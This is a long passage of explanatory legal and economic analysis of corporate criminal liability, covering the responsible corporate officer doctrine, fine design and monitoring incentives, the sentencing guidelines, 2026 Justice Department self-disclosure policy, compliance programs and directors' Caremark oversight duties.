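To convict a senior executive, prosecutors normally have to prove that the executive took part in the crime with a guilty mind. The responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law is an exception. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a small drug company that had shipped adulterated and mislabeled drugs, although the jury had failed to agree on whether the company was guilty. The Court held that the statute did not require awareness of wrongdoing, and that anyone with a responsible share in the shipment could be guilty.

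The Court applied the doctrine to a much larger company in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. After inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about the problem. He said he had passed the matter to subordinates he trusted, but a later inspection found rodents again. Acme pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Park. The justices upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had not done so. An executive who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defense.

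Park's fine was $50 on each of five counts, although the law allowed up to a year in prison for a first offense. His case shows how criminal law can make executives watch for violations by holding them liable without proof that they knew of one. Extending this approach to serious crimes would be controversial, and Coffee expects most lawyers to resist criminal liability for executives who were merely negligent. He suggests that courts should instead limit bonuses and stock awards for all senior managers while a convicted company is on probation. Executives would then lose money for failing to watch their colleagues, and no one would have to prove which of them was at fault.

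### Who gets charged

Critics of corporate settlements complain that companies use shareholders' money to protect executives, and some evidence supports them. Garrett found that prosecutors had charged individuals in about a third of the cases that companies settled through federal deferred prosecution agreements between 2001 and 2014. The share was 62% for organizations sentenced in fiscal 2025, but most of those were small, and a small company's crime is usually easier to trace to its owner or manager. BNP Paribas, a French bank, paid $8.9 billion in 2014 for violating American sanctions, and no individual faced prosecution.

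According to Coffee, defense lawyers used to refuse settlements unless prosecutors promised not to indict any executives. In 2015 the deputy attorney general, Sally Yates, sharply restricted such promises, but the first Trump administration later weakened her policy. Companies can also shift the blame to someone junior. Coffee's example is Boeing, which blamed its former chief test pilot for misleading regulators about the 737 Max airliner. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

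Coffee concludes that prosecutors should use the threat of charging a company to build cases against its executives. The company holds the emails and can dismiss staff who refuse to answer its questions, and few prosecutors' offices could afford an investigation on the same scale. He would therefore generally deny a company a deferred prosecution agreement unless it reported itself or identified a senior official who was involved. Charging the company and its managers together also saves effort, because the same evidence can be used against both and each defendant has a reason to testify against the others. But if prosecutors settle with the company before they have this evidence, they lose their main means of getting it.

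### Innocent shareholders

The New York Central's lawyers made the old complaint that fines punish innocent stockholders. Coffee replies that damages in ordinary lawsuits fall on the same people, and few critics call those unjust. He also argues that shareholders have more power than they used to. Institutions such as pension and mutual funds own over 70% of the stock of large American companies, and the three biggest asset managers alone own about 23%. In Delaware, where most large companies are incorporated, the holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove the whole board by signing a document.

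Having this power does not give investors a reason to use it. As Coffee acknowledges, an asset manager with shares in 10,000 companies loses very little when one of them pays a fine, and it competes with its rivals by keeping costs down. Shareholders may also have bought their shares after the crime, from people who kept the profit. The better defense of making shareholders pay is that somebody will bear the cost of the crime, and they chose an investment whose risks they can spread and whose losses are limited to what they paid. A worker whose plant closes because of a fine has a much stronger complaint than a shareholder does.

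### Whether civil liability would be enough

Kraakman's doubts about a separate criminal liability for companies draw on two critiques from 1996. Daniel Fischel and Alan Sykes argued that a company's penalty should make it monitor its employees, and should therefore equal the social cost of the crime, adjusted for the chance of detection. Criminal penalties do not follow this formula, and if they are too high, the company will spend more on prevention than the crime would cost society. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties may discourage monitoring in professional firms. Vikramaditya Khanna asked why anyone should prefer a criminal penalty to a civil one of the same size. Criminal cases generally cost more to bring, and the stigma of a conviction is hard to predict. Stigma is also wasteful, because nobody receives the value of a company's lost reputation, whereas the government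 can spend the money from a fine.

Coffee answers that criminal law isn't especially harsh on companies. In 47% of the 255 criminal cases that Garrett studied from 2001 to 2012, the company paid no criminal fine, and prosecutors appeared content with what regulators had collected. This weakens the claim that criminal fines are excessive, but it doesn't answer Khanna's argument. Even a company that faces only civil claims may help prosecutors convict its managers if the settlement requires it to. The remaining reason to prosecute the company is the blame that, in Buell's view, a criminal case adds.

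### Blame and what employees think is right

Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century English judge, supposedly asked how anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". The Heritage Foundation's *Rethinking Vicarious Criminal Liability* makes the narrower objection that US federal law holds companies responsible for crimes whether or not they were themselves culpable. This is a good argument against that federal rule, respondeat superior, but it is weaker against Australia's corporate culture test, under which a company's own culture can establish its fault.

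*In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2000) argues that companies can deserve blame because the community recognizes them as having identities distinct from their owners and staff, and because they can express moral judgments. On this view, a conviction is needed because a civil penalty does not condemn the company. Taslitz (2011) bases corporate punishment on reciprocity, the idea that people owe good for good and deserve harm for harm. Someone who thinks only conscious beings can deserve blame will not accept either argument. But a conviction could still affect how employees behave, even if the company is only a legal fiction.

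In *Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen and Kornhauser point to studies showing that people usually make ethical decisions quickly and intuitively, tend to favor their own interests, and then distort the facts to keep thinking of themselves as good. A law can counter this by marking conduct as wrong, but only if people make their decisions in a setting where the wrong is hard to ignore. For employees, the company controls that setting. It can treat legal rules as ethical requirements or as obstacles to profit. If it promotes a top salesperson who broke the rules, colleagues learn not to take the rules seriously.

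Companies can also weaken guilt. An employee who breaks the law for the team may feel loyal rather than dishonest, since colleagues are close by and the victims are distant or unknown. Tight deadlines leave little time to reflect. People tend to feel less guilt or shame when they share responsibility for a harmful decision, so a company that gives a task to a group with nobody in charge of compliance makes employees feel less bad about misconduct. In the engineer's case, a manager who keeps asking about the launch date but never about the test has made the false entry seem like a way to help the team.

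Arlen and Kornhauser conclude that the state must hold companies liable for all their employees' misconduct, with penalties large enough that no company profits from it. They reject a defense for companies with good compliance programs, such as the one in Britain's failure-to-prevent offenses, because line managers can undo in daily work what the program teaches. They infer from studies of how individuals decide that a company will change its targets, promotions and deadlines after a conviction, and that its employees will then think differently about the law. The studies did not measure either effect.

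The argument also works only if the authorities catch most offenders. Arlen and Kornhauser say that condemnation will not deter employees who can profit from a crime without fear of punishment, and that officials rarely detect corporate crime on their own. They would therefore offer companies substantial rewards for reporting misconduct and identifying the people responsible.

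## Why a plain fine can discourage monitoring, and how to correct it

A company that monitors its employees closely will discover crimes it would otherwise have missed, and prosecutors may use those discoveries against it. In 1994 Jennifer Arlen, a law professor and economist, showed that this risk can defeat the purpose of a corporate fine, because a company that pays the same fine whether or not it monitors its employees may be better off not monitoring them.

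### An example with ten crimes

Suppose employees of a large company commit 10 crimes a year when nobody monitors them. The authorities detect 10% of the crimes and fine the company $100 million for each one they detect. On average the company pays for one crime a year, so its expected annual cost is $100 million.

The company could buy a monitoring system for $2 million. The system would deter some employees, reducing the number of crimes to eight, but it would also double the chance of detection, to 20%. The company would then expect to be fined for 1.6 crimes a year. It would pay $160 million in fines plus $2 million for the system, which is $62 million more than it would pay without monitoring.

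Raising the fine makes this worse. With a fine of $200 million, expected fines are $200 million without monitoring and $320 million with it. Monitoring reduces the company's expected fines only if the drop in crime outweighs the rise in detection. Detection doubles here, so the number of crimes would have to fall by more than half.

If a company with a monitoring system instead pays only $50 million for each detected crime, its expected fines fall to $80 million. Even with the cost of the system, it pays less than the $100 million it would expect to pay without monitoring. If each crime does $10 million of harm, the system prevents $20 million of harm, the same amount the company saves in fines. These amounts match because both fines follow Posner's rule and equal the harm from a crime divided by the chance of detection, which is 10% without monitoring and 20% with it. Each crime therefore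 costs the company $10 million on average whether or not it monitors, so the company gains from any system that costs less than the harm it prevents.

The example assumes that the company earns nothing from the crimes. If each crime brought in $3 million, preventing two would cost the company another $6 million. With the lower fine, the system would still be worth buying.

### Why looking makes detection likelier

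*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' calls to deter fraud. If the government suspects fraud, it can demand the recordings, and American companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination. Prosecutors investigating the trading firm Princeton Newport used its own trading records and taped calls. Employees may also tell the authorities what an internal investigation found, especially if the government pays for information.

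Many internal checks do not have this drawback. Locking a drug warehouse or requiring two people to approve a payment makes theft harder without producing evidence against the company. Bonuses that depend on long-run profits make crime less rewarding for employees, because a later fine reduces the bonus. Arlen and Kraakman call these preventive measures, and an ordinary fine of the right size gives companies good reason to adopt them. The problem is with what they call policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, which make punishment more likely.

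Even when policing lowers a company's expected fines, it may not lower them enough to justify its cost. Suppose a better system costs $30 million, cuts the number of crimes from 10 to four, and again doubles detection. It prevents $60 million of harm. But with the $100 million fine, the company's expected fines fall only from $100 million to $80 million, so it doesn't buy the system. A fine above $150 million would make the system worth buying. But then a company that did monitor would expect to pay more than $30 million for every crime, three times the harm, and would spend too much on prevention or give up useful business to avoid the risk. Arlen and Kraakman conclude more generally that no single fixed fine can produce the right amount of policing along with the right amounts of other prevention and business activity.

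### Strict, duty-based and composite liability

Arlen and Kraakman compare several ways of holding a company liable. Under strict liability, it pays for its employees' crimes whatever precautions it took. Under duty-based liability, it pays only if it failed to take the precautions the law requires. Under composite liability, it always pays something, but pays less if it monitored, reported and cooperated.

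Duty-based liability stops penalizing companies for detecting crimes. In the example, a company that buys the $2 million system pays nothing beyond that, however many crimes are discovered. Its threats to employees also become more believable. Under strict liability, a broker who knows that the firm records calls may doubt that anyone listens to them, because finding a fraud can only cost the firm money. If the firm escapes liability by listening, the broker has more reason to worry about being caught.

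But eight crimes still occur, and the company pays nothing for the $80 million of harm they cause. Its prices leave out that harm, so it does more business than it would if it bore the full cost. It also has no reason to take precautions that the law does not list. Suppose changing its bonus scheme would cost $5 million and prevent four of the eight crimes. A company that pays $50 million for each detected crime would make the change because it would save $40 million in expected fines, but a company with complete immunity would save nothing. Courts could try to add bonuses to the list of duties, but the same bonuses often reward both good work and profitable crime.

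Arlen and Kraakman propose composite liability to keep both incentives. Companies that neglect their duties would pay a high penalty, and companies that fulfill them would pay a lower one. The lower penalty would still equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, or $50 million in the example. The drawback is the administrative cost of deciding whether each company fulfilled its duties.

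### Why reporting needs its own reward

A discount for monitoring does not give a company a reason to report what it finds. Suppose the 20% of crimes detected under monitoring are ones the company itself discovers and reports, paying a $50 million fine for each. If it finds another and stays silent, there is a one-in-four chance the authorities will learn of the crime anyway. If they would then impose the same $50 million fine, the expected fine for staying silent is only $12.5 million, so the company keeps quiet.

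The government could encourage reporting by lowering the fine for a reported crime below $12.5 million. But since only a fifth of crimes come to light, a company that reports would then expect to pay less than $2.5 million, a quarter of the harm, for each crime its employees commit. It would have ample reason to look for crimes but too little to prevent them. Alternatively, the government could keep the $50 million fine for companies that report and charge more than $200 million for concealment. This is closer to Arlen and Kraakman's scheme and preserves the incentive to prevent crime. However, a company worth $150 million couldn't pay the larger fine, so it would again face Coffee's deterrence trap.

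Companies also need a reward for cooperating, because a company may report a crime and still protect the profitable salesperson who committed it. If employees expect this protection, monitoring will not deter them much, and the number of crimes will not fall.

### The sentencing guidelines

The federal sentencing guidelines for organizations had already moved in this direction in 1991. They tied the recommended fine to what the company had done before and after the crime, but did not change the rule for convicting companies.

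A judge begins with a base fine, which is the largest of the company's gain, an amount from a table of offenses, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which starts at five points for every company. The judge adds points if senior people took part in the crime, condoned it or deliberately ignored it, or if tolerance of it was pervasive among people with substantial authority. This increase can be up to five points, depending on the company's size. Past offenses, breaches of court orders and obstruction of justice also add points.

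A company's score drops by three points if it had an effective compliance program when the crime took place. It drops by five if the company promptly reported the crime, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility, or by two if it cooperated and accepted responsibility but did not report the crime. The final score determines the minimum and maximum multipliers for the recommended fine. At a score of 10 or more, the recommended fine is two to four times the base fine. At zero or below, it is 5% to 20% of the base fine.

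The engineer who falsified a safety record acted without senior managers, so that company would start with five points. If the base fine were $10 million, the recommended fine would depend on the company's conduct as follows:

| What the company did | Score | Recommended fine |
|---|---|---|
| No effective program, no report, no cooperation | 5 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Cooperated and accepted responsibility | 3 | $6 million to $12 million |
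| Had an effective program | 2 | $4 million to $8 million |
| Reported, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | $0.5 million to $2 million |
| Had an effective program and also reported, cooperated and accepted responsibility | −3 | $0.5 million to $2 million |

In principle, the discount for having a program is large enough to solve the monitoring problem. A 60% cut would reduce the $100 million fine in the example to $40 million, but hardly any convicted company has earned it. A company loses the discount if it unreasonably delays reporting a crime it knows about, so it can't get credit for its program while hiding what the program found. However, the last two rows show that once the company in the example has reported, having had a program doesn't reduce its fine any further.

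The guidelines also depart from the theory on the size of the penalty. Fines of up to four times the loss can match the harm on average only if the authorities detect at least a quarter of crimes. At the example's 10% detection rate, the fine would have to be 10 times the loss. Restitution, regulators' penalties and lost business narrow the gap by an uncertain amount. Arlen and Kraakman concluded in 1997 that the guidelines did not give companies adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report, and they doubted that one set of rules could suit every corporate crime.

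### What prosecutors offer in late 2026

Sentencing rules directly affect only companies that are charged and convicted. For large companies, the terms on which prosecutors will refrain from prosecuting usually matter more. The Department of Justice's foreign bribery unit adopted a policy of rewarding self-reporting in 2016, and the Criminal Division extended it to all its cases in 2018, according to the department's *Corporate Enforcement* page. On March 10, 2026, the department issued its first policy covering all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. On October 1, 2026, its new Fraud Division issued a memo, Directive 26-12, telling the division's prosecutors to follow the department's broader policies, as MLex reported in *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*.

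The policy has three tiers, which the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) describes:

- Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and promptly puts things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as especially egregious conduct or a similar offense within five years. The company must still give up its gains and compensate victims where appropriate.
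- If the company cooperates and puts things right but its report narrowly fails to qualify, or if there are aggravating circumstances, prosecutors may offer a non-prosecution agreement. It lasts less than three years and involves no outside monitor. The fine is 50% to 75% below the bottom of the guidelines range.
- Other companies can get at most 50% off, and prosecutors decide what form the case takes.

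To qualify for the first tier, a company must normally report misconduct before the department knows of it or is about to learn of it. A company can still qualify after a whistleblower has gone to the department if it reports within 120 days of receiving the whistleblower's internal complaint. The department also pays whistleblowers under a pilot program that began in August 2024. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement*, an award can reach 30% of the first $100 million the government collects in forfeiture. These awards make silence riskier for a company, so a smaller discount is enough to get it to report.

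Balt, a medical device maker, was the first company to benefit. Its internal investigation had found bribes to a doctor at a French hospital that bought its devices. Balt reported the bribes, disciplined staff, tightened its controls and gave up its gains, and the department declined to prosecute on March 17, 2026 (National Law Review, *Firms May Avoid DOJ Prosecution With Voluntary Self-Reporting*, 2026). The Fraud Division made its first such decision in July. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, that case concerned Campus Eye, which was allegedly involved in a kickback scheme in which Medicare and other insurers paid more than $3.7 million for duplicate and unnecessary eye tests.

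In the example, this policy rewards reporting very generously. If a company that monitors and reports only has to repay the $10 million of harm from each crime that comes to light, it expects to pay $16 million a year plus $2 million for the system, compared with $100 million if it does not monitor. But each crime then costs it only $2 million on average, a fifth of the harm. Bad publicity and lawsuits may raise that figure. Unless they do, companies have a strong incentive to find crimes but little incentive to redesign the bonuses and targets that lead to them. A company can qualify even if it had no good compliance program when the crime took place, as long as it has one by the time prosecutors assess its response.

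### Telling a real program from a paper one

The quality of the compliance program still counts when the company did not report, or when prosecutors are deciding whether aggravating facts call for a charge. The Department of Justice's rulebook directs prosecutors to assess the program both at the time of the offense and at the time of the charging decision. They ask whether it is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough money and authority, and whether it works in practice. The department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) provides further guidance, but there is no formula. Prosecutors are also assessing a program that has failed in the case before them, and they have to decide whether poor design or bad luck caused the failure.

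Krawiec (2005), in *Organizational Misconduct*, argues that courts and agencies cannot reliably tell whether a compliance program works. They can see codes of conduct, training records and hotlines, but have little information about whether any of these reduce crime. Companies therefore buy cheap, visible programs that lower their penalties without changing how they do business. Employees know these programs are only for show, so they aren't deterred by them.

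The example can show how serious the problem is. Suppose a paper program costs $500,000 and has no effect on crime or detection, and that courts cannot distinguish it from the real one. The company's expected yearly cost, in millions of dollars, is then:

| Program | Same $100 million fine for all | $50 million fine with a program | No fine with a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
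| Paper | 100.5 | 50.5 | 0.5 |
| Real | 162 | 82 | 2 |

The real program is never the cheapest choice. With the halved fine, courts would have to detect about 63% of paper programs to make a real one cheaper than a paper one. A larger gap between the two fines would lower that threshold. If companies without a real program paid $300 million per detected crime, detecting 13% of paper programs would be enough, as long as courts never mistook a real program for a fake. Every such mistake makes honest monitoring more expensive, and companies that monitor face more cases because they expose more crimes.

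Krawiec cites several large studies in which companies with the compliance structures that courts favor had more misconduct than companies without them. This does not prove that the programs were useless, because companies with more misconduct have more reason to adopt them. Krawiec also suggests that lawmakers keep rewarding compliance programs despite the weak evidence because companies find them cheaper than changing a profitable practice, and because lawyers, consultants and compliance staff earn their living from such programs.

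Krawiec's alternative is strict liability with lower penalties for companies that report crimes and cooperate, along with rules limiting the use of internal findings as evidence against the company. A court could then ask whether a program had produced useful information in this case and whether the company had used it to punish those responsible, rather than guess whether the program works in general. A program that exists only on paper would rarely pass, since it finds nothing to report. The department's 2026 policy is close to this approach. A company could still report minor crimes and conceal serious ones, for which it would expect less leniency.

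Outside monitors could supply some of the missing information about whether a company's program works after a settlement, but prosecutors have been using them sparingly. The Fraud Section took 15 corporate enforcement actions in 2025, including three indictments, and imposed no monitors in its settlements, according to Tonolli, a lawyer who reviewed the actions.

### Blaming employees and teaching them to hide

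Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, compares a compliance program to insurance. People with insurance may take less care because someone else will bear the loss. Similarly, a company that has bought enough compliance to protect itself may care less about preventing crime, since the blame will fall on "wayward" employees. Laufer describes company lawyers helping prosecutors build cases against subordinates to reduce the company's liability.

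The sentencing guidelines give companies a strong reason to attribute a crime to a junior employee rather than a senior executive. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees faces a base fine of $10 million and neither reports the crime nor cooperates with investigators. If a senior executive took part, the company's culpability score is 10 and it will normally lose the credit for its compliance program, so the recommended fine is $20 million to $40 million. If the company can show that a junior employee acted alone despite an effective program, the range is $4 million to $8 million.

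Composite liability is meant partly to get companies to hand over guilty employees, and the department says it rewards disclosure so that it can prosecute individuals. The harm Laufer describes arises when a company hands over the employee but doesn't disclose the targets that made the crime attractive. Under the department's rules, a company should not escape liability merely by handing over employees. Prosecutors should also examine its pay plans and how it treated internal complaints, but much of that information comes from the company.

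A compliance program can also make crime harder to detect. In *The Criminalization of Compliance*, Haugh (2017) describes how the chip maker Intel enforced its antitrust rules. Its lawyers searched managers' files without warning, as investigators would, then had outside attorneys cross-examine the responsible executive in front of colleagues. Intel's general counsel thought anyone who had watched this would avoid writing memos "that will make you squirm". In 2001 the *Harvard Business Review* presented the program as a model.

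In 2009, New York's attorney general sued Intel for trying to shut out competitors. The complaint quoted executives warning one another about their wording and asking colleagues to delete emails, and it alleged that Intel's compliance program had taught them to hide violations rather than avoid them. Intel later settled for $6.5 million without having to change its practices, so no court decided whether that allegation was true. In the ten-crime example, a program like the one alleged could lower the chance of detection while still earning the company the discount for monitoring.

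Haugh attributes such failures to companies imitating criminal law. He argues that vague rules, intrusive searches and uneven discipline make employees see the program as illegitimate, which makes it easier for them to justify breaking the rules. He draws on research into how offenders excuse their conduct. Intel's history illustrates his account but does not show that a gentler program would have done better.

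### Whether an effective program should be a full defense

Andrew Weissmann, who had led the Justice Department's task force on the collapse of the energy company Enron, goes much further than a discount in *Rethinking Criminal Corporate Liability* (2007), written with Newman. The paper proposes that prosecutors should have to prove both the employee's crime and that the company lacked reasonably effective policies to prevent it. This is more favorable to companies than Britain's failure-to-prevent offenses, which put the burden of proof on the company.

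If a company already has the controls that a court or prosecutor would demand after a conviction, they see nothing left for a conviction to deter. They also do not think a company deserves punishment simply for having employed a criminal. They point out that the Supreme Court has limited employers' liability for punitive damages and for some discrimination claims, so, oddly, it can be easier to convict a company than to win such a civil claim against it. They add that a full defense would give boards a powerful reason to build programs that prosecutors could never set up and supervise themselves.

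They also worry about prosecutors' power. Few large companies will risk an indictment, so prosecutors can extract settlements without proving much. Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase paid to settle with New York prosecutors over their dealings with Enron, even though the district attorney reportedly said he could not prove a criminal case. In another settlement, federal prosecutors required the New York Racing Association to install slot machines or try to hire someone who would. Companies would have more leverage in such talks if they had a defense that could realistically succeed at trial.

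The ten-crime example supports Arlen and Kornhauser's objection that daily management can undo a sound program. A company whose program guarantees immunity has no financial reason to make the $5 million change to its bonus scheme. A full defense would also give the company no separate reason to report a crime that its program had uncovered.

When courts can't tell real programs from paper ones, the last column of the table shows a difference of only $1.5 million between them, so even a small risk that a paper program would be exposed could persuade a company to buy a real one. Wrongly rejecting real programs matters more. If juries rejected 10% of real programs, they would have to reject at least 17.5% of paper ones to keep a real program worthwhile. Weissmann and Newman's rule on the burden of proof would lower both rejection rates, and nobody knows whether juries could keep them far enough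 apart.

Weissmann and Newman can reply that a company acquitted of a crime still faces civil claims, where they accept that strict liability is often appropriate. Arlen and Kraakman's model does not require the residual penalty to be criminal. But civil damages would have to exceed the harm in the cases that are discovered to make up for undiscovered crimes. If a court awards only the $10 million of harm and a fifth of crimes are discovered, each crime costs the company $2 million on average. That is the same amount as under the department's 2026 policy, but a company has to report the crime to get those terms from prosecutors, whereas a full defense would be available to a company that had not reported it.

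## How the penalty reaches shareholders and directors

A company pays its own fine, but its directors and senior managers decide how closely to watch employees. A penalty can affect those directors and managers by lowering the share price, which costs them money if they own stock and may turn shareholders against them. Shareholders may also sue the directors personally for failing to oversee the company.

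### Separating the fine from lost business

Economists measure the effect on the share price with event studies. They use the whole market's movement on the day of an announcement to estimate how the company's shares would have moved without the news, and attribute any difference to the news. Suppose a company worth £1 billion is fined £2 million, and its shares end the day 2% below that estimate. Shareholders have lost £20 million, of which the fine accounts for £2 million. Economists call the other £18 million a reputational loss, meaning that investors expect customers to leave or business partners to demand better terms.

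Reputational losses are hard to measure in American cases because news of the investigation, charges, settlement and private lawsuits can come out over several years. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoids this problem by using British cases from 2001 to January 2011. In those years, the financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange announced nothing until they had decided on a penalty, and shareholders rarely sued afterwards, so one announcement contained almost all the news. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine.

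The loss appeared only when a company had wronged its own customers or investors. When the victims did not trade with the company, as in money-laundering cases, the announcement had no effect on the share price. Earlier American studies found much the same. Customers have a reason to leave a bank that has cheated people like them, but few will change banks because theirs handled a drug dealer's cash. Shareholders may therefore lose little beyond the fine when a company's crime harms outsiders.

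Armour and colleagues also found that the reputational loss did not depend on the size of the fine, so a government that doubles a fine will not necessarily double what shareholders lose.

Part of a fall in share price may not be a penalty. If a company's profits depended on fraud, investors who discover this will expect lower profits, and shareholders will lose value they would never have had without the crime. Armour and colleagues ruled this out as the explanation for their British results. Coffee thinks it explains why Enron's shares fell as the company approached bankruptcy.

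### Record fines and rising shares

According to Coffee, share prices almost never fall when authorities announce a penalty, even a record one. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, more than 200 times its previous record, and Facebook's shares rose 1.8% that day. The 25 largest global financial institutions paid more than $285 billion in penalties between 2005 and 2015, and Flore, Degryse and colleagues (2021) found in *Forgive me all my sins* that the announcements raised banks' share prices and lowered their borrowing costs. *The impact of announcements of regulatory and law enforcement penalties* (2024), which covers nearly 600 penalties on banks in the United States, also reports unusually high returns on the day of the announcement.

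But shares can rise on the day of a fine that costs shareholders a great deal. Suppose investors expect a company to pay $7 billion and it settles for $5 billion. Its value rises by $2 billion, although shareholders are still $5 billion poorer than they would be without the fine. The share price fell earlier, when investors first heard of the case. Coffee accepts that prices often drop then, and he does not conclude that criminal law cannot deter public companies.

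Lopez-de-Silanes, McCahery and Pudschedl (2022) found in *Corporate Governance and value preservation* that bank shares fell significantly after the leak of reports in which banks had told the US Treasury about suspicious transactions. That fall may reflect expected fines as much as lost customers. The European Central Bank (2019) analysed fines of at least $100 million and concluded that they had a large impact on the returns investors expected from euro area banks' shares.

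The small size of most fines is better evidence for Coffee's view than the share price on announcement day. Garrett's average fine is 0.04% of the company's market value, or 0.09% with restitution and surrendered profits included. For a company worth $10 billion, 0.09% is $9 million, which is less than its market value changes on an ordinary day.

### Selling and voting

Shareholders who dislike how a board has handled legal compliance can sell their shares or vote against the directors. The largest owners rarely do either for this reason. State Street, one of the three biggest asset managers, holds its shares for the long term, and such firms hold much of their money in index funds, which keep a stock while it is in the index. Coffee writes that large investors exercise their power to remove directors only in exceptional cases, though they now regularly take part in contests over board seats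 and even in lawsuits. This shows that they have become more active in general, but not that they punish boards for neglecting compliance.

Arlen (2023), in *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*, suggests that companies and their shareholders often profit from weak internal checks, because compliance is expensive and the authorities catch few crimes.

### Managers and directors with stock

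Managers and directors usually own shares in their company, so they lose money when the price falls, even if no shareholder complains. Chief executives of large American companies received about 60% of their pay in stock and options, according to a 2015 survey that Coffee cites. Armour, Gordon and Min argue in *Short-Changing Compliance* (2018) that this kind of pay nevertheless leads managers to spend too little on compliance.

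Part of the problem is that penalties can come years after the misconduct begins. Wells Fargo, a large American bank, spent nearly a decade opening accounts that customers had not authorized and charging them wrongful fees before the scandal led to heavy fines and a cap on its growth. A manager who plans to sell shares in three years has little to gain from preventing a scandal that would break in six years.

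This matters because companies disclose almost nothing about compliance, so investors can rarely recognize a good program and bid up the share price at once. Armour and colleagues use a formal model to show why managers may prefer not to disclose. A compliance program is worth most to a company with a high risk of misconduct, so investors may take the announcement of a large program as bad news.

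Suppose investors expect a company to lose $5 million to future scandals. Its managers know that the expected loss is $40 million, and that a $10 million program would cut it to $10 million. The program would save shareholders a net $20 million. But if the managers announce it and explain why they need it, investors will expect $20 million in costs instead of $5 million, and the company's value will fall by $15 million. If the managers do nothing, the share price will hold until a scandal breaks, and by then they may have sold their shares.

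Stock options make this worse. The holder gains when the share price rises but has nothing more to lose once the options are worthless, and so has less reason to value compliance, whose main benefit is preventing large falls. Coffee gives the example of Valeant, a drug company that paid its chief executive $1 million a year in cash. He would receive no additional shares unless shareholders' three-year return reached 15%, and about 1.2 million shares if it reached 45%. Valeant bought drugs that had no clear competitor and raised some prices by 600% or more. A criminal investigation followed, and Valeant's share price fell.

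Boards are supposed to correct managers' short-sightedness. American directors used to receive a modest fixed fee (a median of $18,900 a year in 1985), and critics called them too passive. Directors of public companies now receive most of their pay in stock, which gives them the same reasons as managers to neglect compliance.

Armour and colleagues would make it easier to hold directors liable for compliance failures but limit what they owe to a share of their stock pay. If a scandal cut the share price by 20%, a director might have to return a fifth of that pay. The argument is about incentives, and the scandals it cites do not show how much less companies with stock-paid boards spend on compliance. It also assumes that misconduct usually hurts shareholders. If Arlen is right that crime is often profitable for the company, directors who serve their shareholders faithfully will still choose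 weak checks under this proposal. The law would have to give directors a personal reason to prevent profitable crimes.

### From *Caremark* to Boeing

A shareholder can sue directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company. Shareholders may have gained from weak checks while the crime went undetected, but once the company has paid the penalty, they gain by making the directors cover the loss. The shareholders' lawyers take their fee from the recovery, so even a shareholder with a tiny stake can bring a case.

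Delaware courts have long held that directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, however profitable the crime. In a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy, the judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". But directors who never hear of a crime do not break this rule. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a board with no grounds for suspicion need not set up a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing.

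*In re Caremark* (1996) added a duty to monitor the company. Caremark, a health-care company, had violated the federal law against kickbacks, and its shareholders sued the directors. Chancellor William Allen, the judge who reviewed the settlement, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that they have a reasonable system for learning about the company's legal compliance and business performance. One of his reasons was that federal sentencing guidelines now rewarded companies for compliance programs.

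Arlen, who interviewed Allen, reports that Allen saw inertia and awkwardness as the main obstacles to board monitoring. Directors might worry that monitoring would look like distrust of the managers they worked with, but managers could not take offense if every board had to do it. Allen thought announcing the duty would be enough to change most boards, so he reserved liability for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight.

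The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case against directors of the bank AmSouth. Shareholders must show that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or that they had one and consciously failed to oversee it. Either way, the directors must have known they were neglecting their duty, and gross negligence is not enough. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a compliance program and they had monitored its policies and training, although Arlen considers the program badly under-resourced. A weak program could therefore protect directors as well as lower a company's fine.

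*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty much stricter for some risks. In 2015, a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It had a food-safety program, and managers gave the board general reports. But no board committee was responsible for food safety, the full board had no process for discussing it, and managers had no instructions to pass on bad results. Tests had found listeria, but nobody told the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "essential and mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, and let the suit go ahead.

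Two years later, a Delaware judge applied this reasoning to Boeing, whose 737 MAX airliner had crashed twice. The shareholders' complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, the board did not discuss safety regularly, and managers had no instructions to report safety problems. It also alleged that after the first crash, the directors accepted management's account without an independent assessment, even when newspapers reported a likely technical flaw. The judge held that these allegations, if true, could establish bad faith. The directors settled before trial, so no court decided whether they had acted in bad faith. Their case was separate from Boeing's criminal settlement with the Department of Justice.

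### Why there has to be a breach of law

In *When Does Caremark Have Teeth?*, Arlen explains that directors face the stricter duties when a legal risk is "mission critical". For most legal risks, they need only adopt some kind of compliance program, give it some attention and make sure the company responds in some way to misconduct. For a mission critical risk, they must put a board committee in charge and require managers to report weaknesses and suspected violations to it. The committee must set aside time for these reports and oversee any serious investigation itself.

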